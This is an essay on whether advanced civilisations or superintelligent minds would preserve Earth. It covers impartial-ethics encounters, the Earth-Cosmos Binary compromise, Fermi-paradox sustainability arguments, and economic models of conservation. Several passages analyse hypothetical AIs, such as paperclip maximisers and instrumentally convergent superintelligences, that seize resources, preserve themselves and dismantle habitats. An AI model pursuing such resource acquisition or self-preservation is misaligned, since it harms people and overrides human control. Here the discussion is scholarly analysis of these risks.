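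Peters (2018), in *Does extraterrestrial life have intrinsic value?*, objects to theories that define the good by appealing to nature. Vidal answers that we can't avoid drawing on facts about nature when we decide what is good, and that we should ask when to do it. He accepts the argument that we should promote biodiversity because humans need it, but rejects Herbert Spencer's argument that laws protecting the poor interfere with natural selection. To choose between them, he must already have some idea of what is good that does not come from nature. Peters himself proposes that living creatures have value everywhere because only living things can experience and appreciate the good. That gives Earth's inhabitants value, though an advanced mind could still ask whether other creatures would appreciate the good more.

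The philosopher Luciano Floridi's ethics of information covers even more, because he treats everything that exists as an informational entity, part of what he calls the infosphere. By "entropy" he means damage to these entities, which has nothing to do with heat. According to Vidal, Floridi's principles are that we ought not to cause entropy, ought to prevent and remove it, and ought to help informational entities flourish by "preserving, cultivating and enriching their properties". These principles count against dismantling our planet, with all its genomes, languages and birds' nests, and less strongly against dismantling a lifeless moon. But enriching a thing can mean changing it until little of the original remains, and the principles don't settle how much change is too much. Vidal chooses not to build on them because he thinks information depends on goals. If he is right, a mind with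 very different goals might find little information in us.

The convergence claim needs something close to a combination of Regan's view, which protects the planet's people but not its forests, and Leopold's, which protects the forests but perhaps not the people. Defenders of the claim would have to explain why advanced minds would all settle on that combination when human philosophers who have read the same books do not.

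### When two impartial civilisations meet

An advanced civilisation might seem safe to meet if it valued everybody equally, whatever their species. Baum (2010), in *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter*, examines this possibility and finds that such a meeting could end in cooperation, in mutual neglect or in the death of one side. The result depends mainly on four things:

- whether the two civilisations value the same thing
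- whether they need the same resources to produce it
- whether they are equally efficient at producing it
- whether either can destroy the other

Suppose humans and aliens both want as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs, and both live on a star that supplies 100 units of energy. The aliens turn each unit into 5 units of happiness, and humans turn each into 2. If they share the energy equally, the total happiness is 350. If the aliens have all of it, the total is 500. Humans who cared only about the total would therefore let the aliens have all the energy. If they refused, the aliens would have an impartial reason to destroy them, and would be right to do so by the humans' own ethics.

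This is a version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, an imaginary creature that gets so much pleasure from everything it consumes that utilitarians ought to feed it everything, themselves included. Baum argues that the possibility of meeting extraterrestrials makes the monster more than hypothetical. He also asks whether people who think human superiority justifies eating other species would accept that superior aliens would be justified in eating us.

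The four factors can also lead to better results. If the aliens lived on a kind of energy that humans could not use, neither side would gain by removing the other. They might ignore each other, or cooperate if each could help the other produce more.

In a later essay, Baum imagines two civilisations that value different things. Humans value good experiences, and the aliens are better at having them. The aliens value flourishing ecosystems, and they conclude that humans are better at looking after those. Each civilisation would then want the other to have all the resources, and each might race to destroy itself first. Baum admits this sounds absurd, but he thinks it is only an unusual case of sacrifice for the greater good.

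In practice, a civilisation could usually give up most of its resources without dying. If the humans in the first example kept 1 unit of energy and handed over 99, total happiness would be 497, only 0.6 per cent below the maximum. They could also try to learn how the aliens get so much happiness out of so little energy. But a strict maximiser would still want the last three units of happiness, and impartiality alone gives it no reason to forgo them. So if aliens told us that they value all beings equally, that would not be very reassuring, even if they were sincere.

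### Keeping the Earth and optimising the rest

Baum and Owe (2022) propose a compromise in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. They imagine a genie that can rearrange the accessible universe in any way physics allows but cannot do moral reasoning, and ask what humans should wish for. Part of the problem is whether humans should let something superior in every morally relevant way replace them if everyone would die. Many people feel both that we should make things as good as we can and that accepting this replacement would be terrible.

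Under the Earth-Cosmos Binary, humans would preserve the Earth and some of its surroundings for themselves and other existing life. They would "radically optimise" everything else within reach, rearranging it to produce as much moral value as possible. Baum and Owe leave open where the boundary should go, what to optimise for, and what should happen on Earth. In 2014, Bostrom had similarly considered turning almost the whole accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, while keeping the Milky Way for humans and other life from Earth.

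The proposal is attractive because neither side seems to give up much. The Milky Way contains at least 10¹¹ stars, and the universe contains at least 10¹¹ galaxies. The reserve could include the whole solar system, or even the whole galaxy, and almost all of the universe would remain available. Life on Earth would lose its chance to spread, but so far it has sent only five small probes beyond the solar system. Baum and Owe call the case strong but not definitive.

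They are also sceptical of the objection that we should preserve the whole cosmos, including its lifeless parts. They find it almost unthinkable that turning the Earth into another dead planet would be good, and they think it clearly good to turn dead planets into Earths. A follower of Rolston could accept the first claim and still reject the second, because the wrongness of destroying a living planet doesn't imply that we should bring life to every dead one.

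### Who would accept the bargain?

A strict maximiser would never leave the Earth alone for the Earth's sake, but it might do so to avoid a fight. Suppose it can reach a billion similar stars, and keeping a reserve around one of them reduces what it could otherwise achieve by a billionth. The reserve is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything else by more than about a billionth. Baum and Owe worry that people who disagreed about the future of the cosmos might go to war over it, possibly with nuclear weapons. That danger would easily be large enough to justify the reserve.

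The maximiser has another reason to agree, because it might be wrong about what is valuable or its plans might fail. Baum and Owe mention an AI that tries to maximise happiness but fills the cosmos with smiley faces. Even then, the reserve would still contain something good, as long as the AI respected its boundary.

Both reasons become much weaker if advanced minds have converged on one ethics. They would have no moral disagreement to fight about and, if they were confident in that ethics, little moral uncertainty to hedge against. A single mind with overwhelming power would have nobody to bargain with. The remaining case for the reserve is that preserving the Earth is itself worth more than anything that could replace it. On the earlier figures, leaving the planet as it is would have to be worth at least 990 units beyond its inhabitants' welfare. Someone who shares Cohen's bias towards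 existing valuable things would agree that it is worth something, but Cohen declined to say how much.

An optimiser might also come to want protection for itself. Baum and Owe point out that as it spreads outwards, it may discover better ways of optimising, and would then have to decide whether to tear down its earlier work and start again. If that work consisted of living minds, those minds would be in the position humans are in now. They might prefer a rule that spared existing minds, but only if they cared about their own survival as well as the total being maximised.

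Someone who mainly wants the Earth to survive gets nearly everything from Baum and Owe's bargain. Owe wants the Earth's life to spread, so she would be satisfied only if the optimisers aimed at flourishing ecosystems. Baum values only experience for its own sake, so the bargain is something of a compromise between the two of them. A follower of Rolston would lose almost every undisturbed world. A defender of rights might ask whether anyone may confine future people to the reserve, and Baum and Owe concede that not everyone affected could take part in the decision. Someone who gives priority to reducing suffering would regret that wild animals still suffer inside the reserve, but would probably worry more about what the optimisers were building outside it.

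Aliens could also adopt this bargain, in which case they would preserve their own planet and optimise everything else, including the Earth. To address this problem, Baum and Owe suggest a variant called Indigenous Cosmic Cheese, in which the optimised cosmos has holes, like a Swiss cheese, around every inhabited or otherwise special place. They mention that the Earth might already be inside such a hole, with the optimised part hidden from us.

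This variant would protect us, but the aliens would have less reason to adopt it. A faction that loved its home planet could threaten war unless its fellow aliens spared that planet, but we could not threaten them. They would leave the region around the Earth alone only if their ethics already gave weight to other people's worlds, or if they had some other motive, such as how little they would lose by sparing one small planet.

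## Does long survival select for restraint?

If civilisations that grow without limit die out, the ones that last will be those that restrain themselves, whether or not there are moral truths or any agreement about ethics. But this argument works only if unlimited growth destroys nearly every civilisation that attempts it, and if civilisations that have stopped growing also leave other people's planets alone.

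### The Sustainability Solution

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, question the step from an empty sky to the conclusion that nobody else exists. That step assumes that civilisations keep growing exponentially, by the same percentage every year, as humans seemed to do while they settled the Earth. But human populations that grow like this often exhaust what they live on, and perhaps always do. Haqq-Misra and Baum therefore restrict the argument to fast-growing civilisations:

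1. If a fast-growing civilisation exists, it is here.
2. If it is here, we observe it.
3. We do not observe it.
4. So it is not here, and no fast-growing civilisation exists.

This allows for civilisations that grow slowly. Some may always have done so, like the !Kung San of the Kalahari, and others may have slowed down when they had to. They could have starships and still not have reached us. This also allows for civilisations that grew fast and collapsed, possibly after settling the whole galaxy. Such a "graveyard civilisation" might leave ruins, a few survivors, or an automatic transmitter that keeps running after its builders have died out.

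Haqq-Misra and Baum admit that the revised inference is "still not logically valid", because nobody can prove that we have not observed a fast-growing civilisation. A probe a few metres across could be sitting in the asteroid belt unnoticed. Strictly, the inference is valid, and its weak point is the third premise.

Even if every premise is true, it follows only that fast-growing civilisations do not exist. The galaxy could be full of modest civilisations, or it could have none except ours. The silence is therefore compatible with restraint, but the claim that growth kills civilisations needs separate evidence.

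### What one per cent a year leads to

Some of that evidence is arithmetic. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If this use grows by 1 per cent a year, it reaches a level *L* after ln(*L* / 2 × 10¹³) / ln(1.01) years.

| Level | Watts | Years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from non-solar power warms the Earth by 12°C | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 700 |
| All the sunlight that strikes the Earth | 1.73 × 10¹⁷ | 900 |
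| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3,100 |
| The output of a galaxy | about 10³⁶ | 5,300 |

The first row comes from Mullan and Haqq-Misra's *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018). Nearly all energy ends up as heat, however cleanly or efficiently we use it, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Another 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts from fusion or fission would raise the total by about 18 per cent. The power a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the Earth's temperature would rise from 288 kelvin by a little over 4 per cent, or about 12 degrees. Mullan and Haqq-Misra take this as roughly the most warming that human bodies could stand across the planet. They find that energy use grew by about 2 per cent a year between 1975 and 2015, and at that rate we would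 reach the limit around 2370.

Solar power only delays the problem. Dark panels also warm the planet, because they absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Panels exactly as reflective as the ground would avoid this warming, but at growth rates of 2 to 2.6 per cent they would cover the entire Earth between 2350 and 2460.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra conclude that the Sustainability Solution is a compelling possibility. But waste heat limits what a civilisation can do on a planet, and, as they mention, the civilisation could move its industry elsewhere. People could leave the Earth alone and build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, at least until the swarm began to block the light that life on Earth needs. Waste heat therefore gives a civilisation as much reason to move into space as to stop growing.

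Once a civilisation spreads among the stars, the speed of light limits its growth. If it fills a sphere of radius *R* and its frontier advances at speed *v*, its volume is proportional to *R*³ and grows each year by a fraction 3*v*/*R*. Since *v* can't exceed the speed of light, its territory can grow by 1 per cent a year only until *R* reaches 300 light years. At 3,000 light years the maximum is 0.1 per cent. At best, territory grows with the cube of time, and more slowly once the civilisation has filled the thickness of the galaxy's disc. Exponential growth eventually outpaces cubic growth, so a population that kept growing by a fixed percentage each year would run out of room.

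But this limit slows growth without stopping it. Haqq-Misra and Baum quote a calculation by the astrophysicist Michael Hart, in which a frontier moving steadily at a tenth of the speed of light crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. A frontier moving at a steady speed does not grow exponentially, so Hart's conclusion does not depend on exponential growth. Even if growth were exponential, it could be very slow. To spread from one star to 10¹¹ stars in ten billion years, a civilisation needs to grow by only about 2.5 parts in a billion each year, or 25 extra people in the first year for a population of ten billion. A civilisation that is both very old and still confined to a small region must therefore have stopped growing almost completely.

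### Crises that come faster and faster

*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) suggests how growth itself might destroy a civilisation. It builds on research by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that a city's economic output, patents and crime rise faster than its population. If output is proportional to *N*^β, where *N* is the population and β is about 1.2, doubling the population multiplies output by 2.3. Larger cities then grow faster, and their growth equation gives an infinite population in a finite time. A real city runs out of resources before then, unless an innovation resets the process first.

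As the population *N* grows, the time until the next crisis shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*^(β−1). With β at 1.2, a population a million times larger faces crises about 16 times as often. If a town of 10,000 people has 160 years before its next crisis, a world of ten billion has ten years, provided it is so closely connected that it behaves as a single city. Eventually an innovation arrives too late and the civilisation collapses, which Wong and Bartlett call burnout. The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which the civilisation sees where it is heading in time and reorganises itself around stability. It would then no longer aim to expand into space.

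Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that the only evidence for this so far comes from patterns in life on Earth. A connected planet may not grow as a city does, and aliens may not build anything like cities. In *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) object to generalising from cities to whole civilisations. Wong and Bartlett list Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá among abandoned great cities, but in each case neighbouring or later societies took over much of the knowledge and resources. Jackson and Criado-Perez add that societies can learn from one another's disasters, and that governments may get better at managing growth. A civilisation might therefore become very good at surviving crises and keep growing. They think they need only show a non-negligible chance of this, and they are right as far as the Fermi paradox is concerned, since even a few such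 civilisations could spread widely enough for us to notice them.

Wong and Bartlett also describe three small awakenings from recent history. Governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The world's nuclear arsenals fell from more than 70,000 warheads to fewer than 14,000. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to stop commercial whaling. All three are cases of restraint, but in the first two people were mainly protecting themselves. Only the whaling agreement did much to help other species, and Wong and Bartlett note that whaling was already declining for other reasons.

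### From sustainable to gentle

Suppose that growth does destroy civilisations, and that every old civilisation has stopped growing. Vakoch, like Lemarchand, thinks that living through such crises may teach a civilisation lasting lessons. Perhaps it does, but survivors tend to learn about the particular danger they faced. A civilisation that came close to nuclear war would have learned to be careful with nuclear weapons, and one that ruined its climate would have learned to look after climates, or at least its own. Neither would have been harmed by mistreating a weaker planet, so it is unclear how either would have learned to treat one well.

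In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) give a more direct reason for hope. Human populations that live sustainably tend to protect their ecosystems, either for their own benefit or for the ecosystems' sake. An alien civilisation that had done this for a very long time would know how to live on what it had, and might not need anything of ours. They conclude, reasonably, that if rapid expansion is unsustainable, contact is less likely to destroy us.

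They also describe an exception, a "maximally expansive" civilisation that spreads as fast as it sustainably can. Its settlers might reach a star, keep their consumption within what it can supply for billions of years, and then send a ship to the next one. They would never exhaust anything, but they would still take the Earth when they got here. The light-speed limit on growth doesn't rule this out, because such a civilisation can keep expanding without growing exponentially. Baum and colleagues mention another danger, that a civilisation that has collapsed and recovered may expand again and consume our resources before its next collapse.

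Aliens' restraint could even give them a reason to attack us. According to Baum and colleagues, aliens who valued other civilisations might see a fast-growing one as a threat to the rest and destroy it while it was still weak. They might already be able to detect our fast growth from changes in the composition of our atmosphere. The danger to us would therefore depend partly on whether the aliens regarded restraint as their own way of life or as a rule for everybody.

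*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) extends the argument to machines. Vallstrom thinks morality evolved because cooperation helps creatures survive. Hunters have good and bad weeks, and the last few kilos of a large kill help a hungry neighbour much more than the hunter who made it. Hunters who share therefore outlive those who don't. Super-AIs that reproduce, vary and compete would face the same pressure. They would also be rich, and Vallstrom points out that human well-being rises only with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds about the same amount. He suggests that wealthy, cooperative minds would see little point in taking over a galaxy.

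This is a plausible account of why such minds might cooperate with one another. It gives less reassurance about how they would treat us, because sharing benefits the hunter only if the neighbour may one day have meat to give back. Vallstrom himself cites experiments with the "dictator game", in which one player divides a sum of money and the other cannot refuse. As the sum grows, the first player gives away a smaller share of it. An advanced mind deciding what to do with the Earth would be in much the same position as that player.

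Diminishing returns are also a weaker reason for restraint than they seem. If value grows with the logarithm of the number of stars, gaining a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars is worth about 37 times as much as gaining a second star, because going from one star to 10¹¹ takes about 37 doublings. A civilisation that thought the second star worth having should want the rest too, unless the difficulty of expanding rose steeply. A mind that wants paperclips may not have diminishing returns at all, if it values the last paperclip as much as the first.

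Vallstrom doesn't expect cooperative minds to look after everyone, either. He thinks an old society would probably help if another old society asked and helping required little sacrifice. It wouldn't try to intervene in everything in the universe, and he doubts that we would blame it for not saving the dinosaurs. Such a society could leave the Earth alone, but that is far from preserving life for its own sake.

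### Nine hundred and ninety-nine and one

All these arguments concern typical long-lived civilisations, but atypical ones may hold most of the territory. Suppose the galaxy contains 1,000 civilisations with one star each, and 999 of them never leave home. The other sends settlers in every direction, and its frontier moves at 1 per cent of the speed of light. A sphere with a radius of *R* light years contains about 0.017*R*³ stars at the density that Mullan and Haqq-Misra use for our neighbourhood.

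| Years of expansion | Radius in light years | Stars it holds | Share of all occupied stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 17 | 2% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 1,100 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 17,000 | 94% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 460,000 | 99.8% |

Throughout this period 99.9 per cent of civilisations are restrained, but before long the expander holds almost all the occupied stars. People on Earth are more like somebody picking an occupied star at random than somebody picking a civilisation at random, because the civilisations that stay at home never come here.

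The same thing can happen inside a civilisation. Mullan and Haqq-Misra warn that "renegade" groups with slightly higher growth rates can dominate a population's total within a few generations. If one family in a thousand grows by 1 per cent a year and the others don't grow at all, its descendants become a majority in about 700 years. A civilisation that wants to stay small therefore has to restrain its own dissidents for as long as it lasts. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each century that some group escapes and starts to expand. Over a million years, or 10,000 centuries, the chance that no group ever does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. For that chance to be 99 per cent, the risk would have to be about one in a million per century.

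A defender of the Sustainability Solution can reply that an expanding civilisation will eventually ruin itself. That may be true of each settlement but not of the civilisation as a whole. If every colony ruins itself after a thousand years but founds two others first, the number of living colonies keeps rising until they run short of stars. One settlement's collapse would also be unlikely to cause another's, since they would be light years apart. "Burning the Cosmic Commons", a 1998 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, models this kind of expansion. The colonists who come to dominate the frontier are the descendants of those who launched ships soonest and sent them fastest, whatever most people back home would have preferred. Survival rewards restraint in a place that nobody can leave, but on an open frontier, using up a star system in order to leave it quickly could be a winning strategy.

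Hanson and three colleagues later applied similar reasoning to the whole universe in the grabby-aliens model. "Grabby" civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they hold, and prevent other civilisations from arising there. In the model's best fit, they control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe by now. We don't see them because they spread at a large fraction of the speed of light, so they would arrive soon after their light did, and because creatures like us can appear only in places they haven't reached. The model also allows for a great many quiet civilisations. If grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations can become grabby for us to expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy. These estimates depend heavily on contested assumptions about how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve,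 but the model shows that nearly all civilisations could practise restraint and still hold very little of the territory that civilisations occupy.

Astronomers have found no sign of such expansion so far. Mullan and Haqq-Misra describe infrared searches for waste heat from civilisations that use most of their galaxy's light, and these searches found none. So either such civilisations are rare, or they are too far away for their light to have reached us, or they don't give off heat in the way astronomers expect.

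### Other ways to be quiet

In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), the physicist Adrian Kent is not convinced that advanced aliens must have grown wise and cooperative. He points out that everything alive presumably descends from creatures that competed successfully for scarce resources. His best guess is that any species in control of significant resources still has "a powerful urge to live and to multiply". He grants that cooperation might turn out to be the better strategy, and says we had better hope so.

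Kent also offers another explanation for the silence. If conspicuous species attract predators, the survivors will mostly be inconspicuous. Some might hide deliberately, and others might lack the initiative to announce themselves. He admits that predators complicate this argument, because they may reveal their own position when they attack, and he doesn't claim that hiding is the likeliest result. But if he is right, a quiet civilisation might leave other planets alone only because it was afraid of being noticed, and it would lose that reason once it was strong enough to fear nobody. It might even attack us to stay hidden, since a conspicuous civilisation nearby could draw attention to it too.

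Kent also answers the objection that Earth isn't worth an advanced civilisation's trouble. He says it may not be worth sending a fleet, but three bored undergraduates with borrowed laboratory equipment might take it on as a holiday project.

Another possibility is that the survivors are no longer intelligent. Ćirković explores this idea in *Permanence*, named after Karl Schroeder's 2002 novel. Species tend to lose traits that stop being useful, as cave fish lost their sight, and a species perfectly suited to its surroundings might no longer need tools or planning. Its descendants could survive for a hundred million years and do little damage. Their restraint would be no evidence of what advanced intelligence leads to, because they would no longer have it.

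Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that intelligence helps a species last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for roughly three billion. Neither has anything like general intelligence. Klotz suggests that intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers the species that uses it, and that even an AI with the right goals would inherit the danger.

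The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets whole groups of related species against a single species, and our own ancestors were around 450 million years ago too. It also gives little reason to expect survivors to be gentle. Cyanobacteria are among the most durable organisms on Earth and are still widespread, yet they transformed the whole planet by filling the atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life at the time.

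There are many other explanations of the silence, including some that don't require civilisations to be kind. Life may be extremely rare, or the galaxy's inhabitants may be watching us from hiding (the zoo hypothesis). *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) proposes that old civilisations are asleep, waiting until the universe is colder and the same energy allows far more computation.

When several explanations predict the silence equally well, observing it doesn't help us choose between them. Suppose that before looking at the sky, you think it equally likely that the galaxy contains thousands of restrained civilisations and that it contains none. Both possibilities lead you to expect silence, so after finding it, you should still think them equally likely. Vallstrom suggests that we can learn about morality from what old societies don't do. For example, nobody has come to Earth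 to relieve our suffering, so advanced minds do not seem to be utilitarians. He says explicitly that this assumes such minds exist. If they don't, we can't learn anything about morality from the fact that nobody came.

### What survival selects for

A civilisation that has lived in one place for a million years must have kept its consumption within its supplies, avoided killing itself with its own weapons, and either prevented its members from spreading or raised members who didn't want to. These conclusions apply only to civilisations that stay in one place, and minds with different motives could have behaved in the same way. One civilisation might love its forests, while another might fear predators or have a government that executes anyone who builds a starship. Wong and Bartlett imagine a people so absorbed in virtual worlds that they lose interest in growth without ever having decided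 to.

A defender of the convergence claim could argue that survival selects for values as well. Restraint that depends on fear or government can lapse, because fear fades when nothing happens for a long time, and governments fall. A people who wanted to live modestly for its own sake would not have this weakness, so over a million years they might well outlast people who were restrained only because they had to be. This argument seems right, though limited, and it would make restraint a final goal for many of the oldest civilisations.

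Long survival could favour only values that help keep a civilisation alive, such as caring about its own soil, climate and limits. Caring about strangers on a planet forty light years away would not help it last longer, unless those strangers could fight back or somebody stronger was watching.

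## When does a rational planner conserve?

A mind can have a reason to conserve resources without caring about strangers. The timber planner wants timber next year as well as this year, so it has a reason to leave some trees standing. Some people generalise from cases like this and expect advanced minds to live sustainably. They argue that a mind that plans over millions of years will preserve whatever it may need later, and since it can't know what that will be, it will preserve nearly everything. If they are right, the orthogonality thesis could be true without mattering much, because minds with quite different goals would all conserve.

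Planning ahead gives a mind reasons both to save and to take as much as it can. Which reason is stronger depends on details such as how fast a forest grows.

### Saving and seizing

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and gaining resources. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. His opening example is a robot that only plays chess, which he thought would be dangerous unless it was designed very carefully.

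Bostrom gave the claim its usual form in the same paper that presents the orthogonality thesis. Some things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

Better technology lets an agent build the same things with less material and energy, but it also increases what the agent can gain by seizing someone else's energy. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and its neighbour each have 100 units of energy, and the maximiser can make 2 paperclips from each unit. Taking the neighbour's energy would gain it 200 paperclips. If it first doubled its efficiency, taking the same energy would gain it 400.

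Efficiency reduces an agent's consumption only if the agent has a modest target and stops when it reaches it. Bostrom doubts that even a modest target would help. A mind that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had 32. Each check would be less useful than the last, but the mind would continue as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to gather the resources.

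His other example is closer to the convergence claim. A superintelligence that cared only about what happens on its home planet would still have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, because it could use the material to build defences around the planet and computers to work out how best to run it. Even small gains would be reason enough, since launching one self-copying probe would start the process. An alien civilisation could therefore value its own forests for their own sake and still dismantle ours for material to protect them.

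Even an impatient mind might want the resources of distant stars, though they would take a long time to reach. Bostrom points out that a mind that gives less weight to later gains also gives less weight to later losses. If a probe will launch a hundred million years from now, the resources it brings in hardly matter to the mind today, but neither do the resources used to launch it. There are exceptions, however. If space travel takes a lot of resources, an agent may find that expansion isn't worthwhile, and an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything. Bostrom also thinks that nobody yet fully understands how the possible existence of powerful rivals would affect this reasoning.

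### How many trees to keep

In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark asked how much of a living stock, such as a population of whales, an owner who wants only profit should keep. His answer depends on the owner's discount rate, which is how much less the owner values a benefit for each year it is delayed.

Let *x* be the size of the stock, *K* the largest stock that the habitat can support, and *r* the rate at which a small stock grows. A standard model puts yearly growth at

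F(*x*) = *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*)

Growth is zero when the habitat is full and fastest when it is half full. Suppose that harvesting costs nothing and that the owner takes each year's growth. If it cuts one more tonne now, it gains a tonne at once but changes every later harvest by F′(*x*), the extra growth that the tonne would have produced. With a discount rate of *d*, losing that much every year for ever costs it F′(*x*)/*d* today. So the owner should keep cutting until F′(*x*) equals *d*. Since F′(*x*) is *r*(1 − 2*x*/*K*), the best stock is

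*x*\* = (*K*/2)(1 − *d*/*r*)

and it is zero once *d* reaches *r*.

Suppose the timber planner owns a full forest of 1,000 tonnes that grows at up to 5 per cent a year. It immediately cuts the forest down to some level and then harvests each year's growth.

| Tonnes kept | Yearly harvest | Total value at a 2% discount rate | Total value at a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
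| 500 | 12.5 | 1,125 | 750 |
| 300 | 10.5 | 1,225 | 910 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At 2 per cent the planner keeps 300 tonnes, or 0.3*K*. At 5 per cent it fells everything.

The planner destroys the forest because even the last few trees grow by only 5 per cent a year, and by its own standard it does at least as well by having the timber now. People often blame extinctions on ignorance or on open access, where nobody holds back because somebody else would take what they left, but this planner knows exactly how the forest grows and is its only owner. It makes no mistakes, so making it more intelligent wouldn't save the forest.

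Real harvests cost money, and this protects some species. The last whales in an ocean are hard to find, and whalers stop looking once a whale costs more to catch than it sells for. But that protection depends on limited technology, and an advanced civilisation that could track every whale from orbit could find the last one cheaply.

Skill at achieving goals does not determine a planner's discount rate, so a highly intelligent planner could still prefer to cut its timber now. Advanced minds might nonetheless be extremely patient, with a discount rate near zero, as a defender of the prudence argument would say. A planner should also account for risk. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that it will not be around to harvest, it should treat later timber roughly as if its discount rate were a percentage point higher.

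Even a perfectly patient planner would fell a forest if it had a more productive use for the timber. Suppose it can turn wood into machines that make more machines, so that its capital grows by 10 per cent a year. A forest that grows by 5 per cent a year is then a poor investment. Such opportunities should become scarcer as a civilisation fills the space around it. Because nothing can expand faster than light, a territory 3,000 light years in radius can grow by at most 0.1 per cent a year. If returns fell that far, even a slow-growing forest would be worth keeping. But by then the civilisation would have had better uses for the forests within its reach for thousands of years.

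The planner might also keep something that doesn't look much like a forest. With a discount rate of zero, the optimal stock is *K*/2, so even the most patient planner would cut down half the trees. It would replace slow-growing oaks with whatever grew fastest, and clear the land if another use were worth more than 12.5 tonnes of timber a year. Clark's model shows how patience can sustain a stock of timber indefinitely, but it doesn't account for the owls that live there.

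### Waiting to find out

The planner in Clark's model knows what everything is worth, but real planners often don't. A habitat might contain something valuable that nobody has noticed yet. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this uncertainty can make it rational to put off an irreversible decision such as destroying a habitat, because a planner who keeps the habitat can still destroy it later.

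Suppose that destroying a habitat yields 60 now or 55 later, and that the habitat, if kept, is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or nothing. A planner that waits to learn the habitat's value can keep it if it is worth 100 and destroy it for 55 if it is worthless. Waiting is therefore worth 77.5 on average, compared with 60 for destroying the habitat now. A planner that ignored the possibility of learning would compare 60 with the average of 50 from keeping the habitat, and would destroy it.

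This is the best version of the prudence argument, because the planner doesn't need to think the habitat is probably valuable. If the chance that the habitat is worth 100 is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 64, and the planner still waits. If the chance is 10 per cent, waiting is worth 59.5, and the planner destroys the habitat now. The two options are worth the same when the chance is one in nine.

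All these figures measure value to the planner. A paperclip maximiser might value a habitat at 100 because a beetle there secretes a useful lubricant for wire-bending machines. If it finds that the beetle makes no such lubricant, it takes the 55. Option value therefore protects a habitat only while the planner still has something to learn about it, and a superintelligence might learn it quickly. It might also need to study only a sample of habitats. If a thousand valleys contain much the same beetles, the planner can learn most of what it wants to know about them by studying one.

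Some planners would not delay destroying a rainforest to study it. Bostrom explains that in the usual model, the value of information is the difference between how well an agent can expect to do with it and without it, so information that will never affect the agent's decisions is worth nothing. Nothing in a rainforest seems likely to change the plans of a mind that wants only to calculate digits of pi, except how quickly the forest would burn. Bostrom adds that the model assumes the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake, so a curious mind would have more reason to wait.

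Better technology also makes destruction less final. Suppose the planner can record the whole habitat for 5 and rebuild it from the record for 20. It can then record the habitat, take the 60 now, and rebuild if the habitat proves to be worth 100. This plan yields 55 plus an even chance of another 80, for an expected value of 95, compared with 77.5 for waiting. Whether the rebuilt habitat is really the same one matters on Cohen's view, but the planner has no reason to consider it.

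Leaving things alone can also be irreversible, since sunlight that escapes into space can't be recovered. A planner that wanted to keep its options open would therefore have as much reason to put out the Sun as a planner whose main goal was to survive as long as possible.

### Energy for a colder universe

*That is not dead which can eternal lie*, by Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković, proposes that civilisations might sleep until the universe is colder. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer equivalent of hibernation. Waiting that long would be an extreme form of prudence.

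The reason to wait is a limit on computing. *Physics of Computation and Information* states that erasing one bit of information produces at least *kT* ln 2 joules of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The same energy can therefore erase twice as many bits at half the temperature. Space is now at about 2.7 kelvin and will keep cooling as the universe expands. Sandberg and his colleagues calculated that a civilisation that waited long enough could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same store of energy.

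A sleeping civilisation would have to be extremely patient. It would wait more than a trillion years, while the value of its stored energy grew by only about 6 parts in 100 billion each year. Clark's rule applies here as it does to forests, so a planner should use the energy now if its discount rate is higher than this growth rate. It should also use it now if it thinks the yearly chance of losing its store to theft, an accident or a change of government is more than about one in 17 billion.

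The physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel, with the economist Robin Hanson, replied in 2019 that waiting would not help anyway. When a computer erases information, it has to put the resulting disorder somewhere. Sandberg and his colleagues assumed that it could go only into the cold background of space. But a computer can also transfer it, bit for bit, into the many things in today's universe that are far from maximum disorder, whatever the temperature of the background. A civilisation can do this without waiting for the far future, when the background may be all that is left. *Physics of Computation and Information* also raises the more basic question of whether a computer that kept all its intermediate results would have to erase anything.

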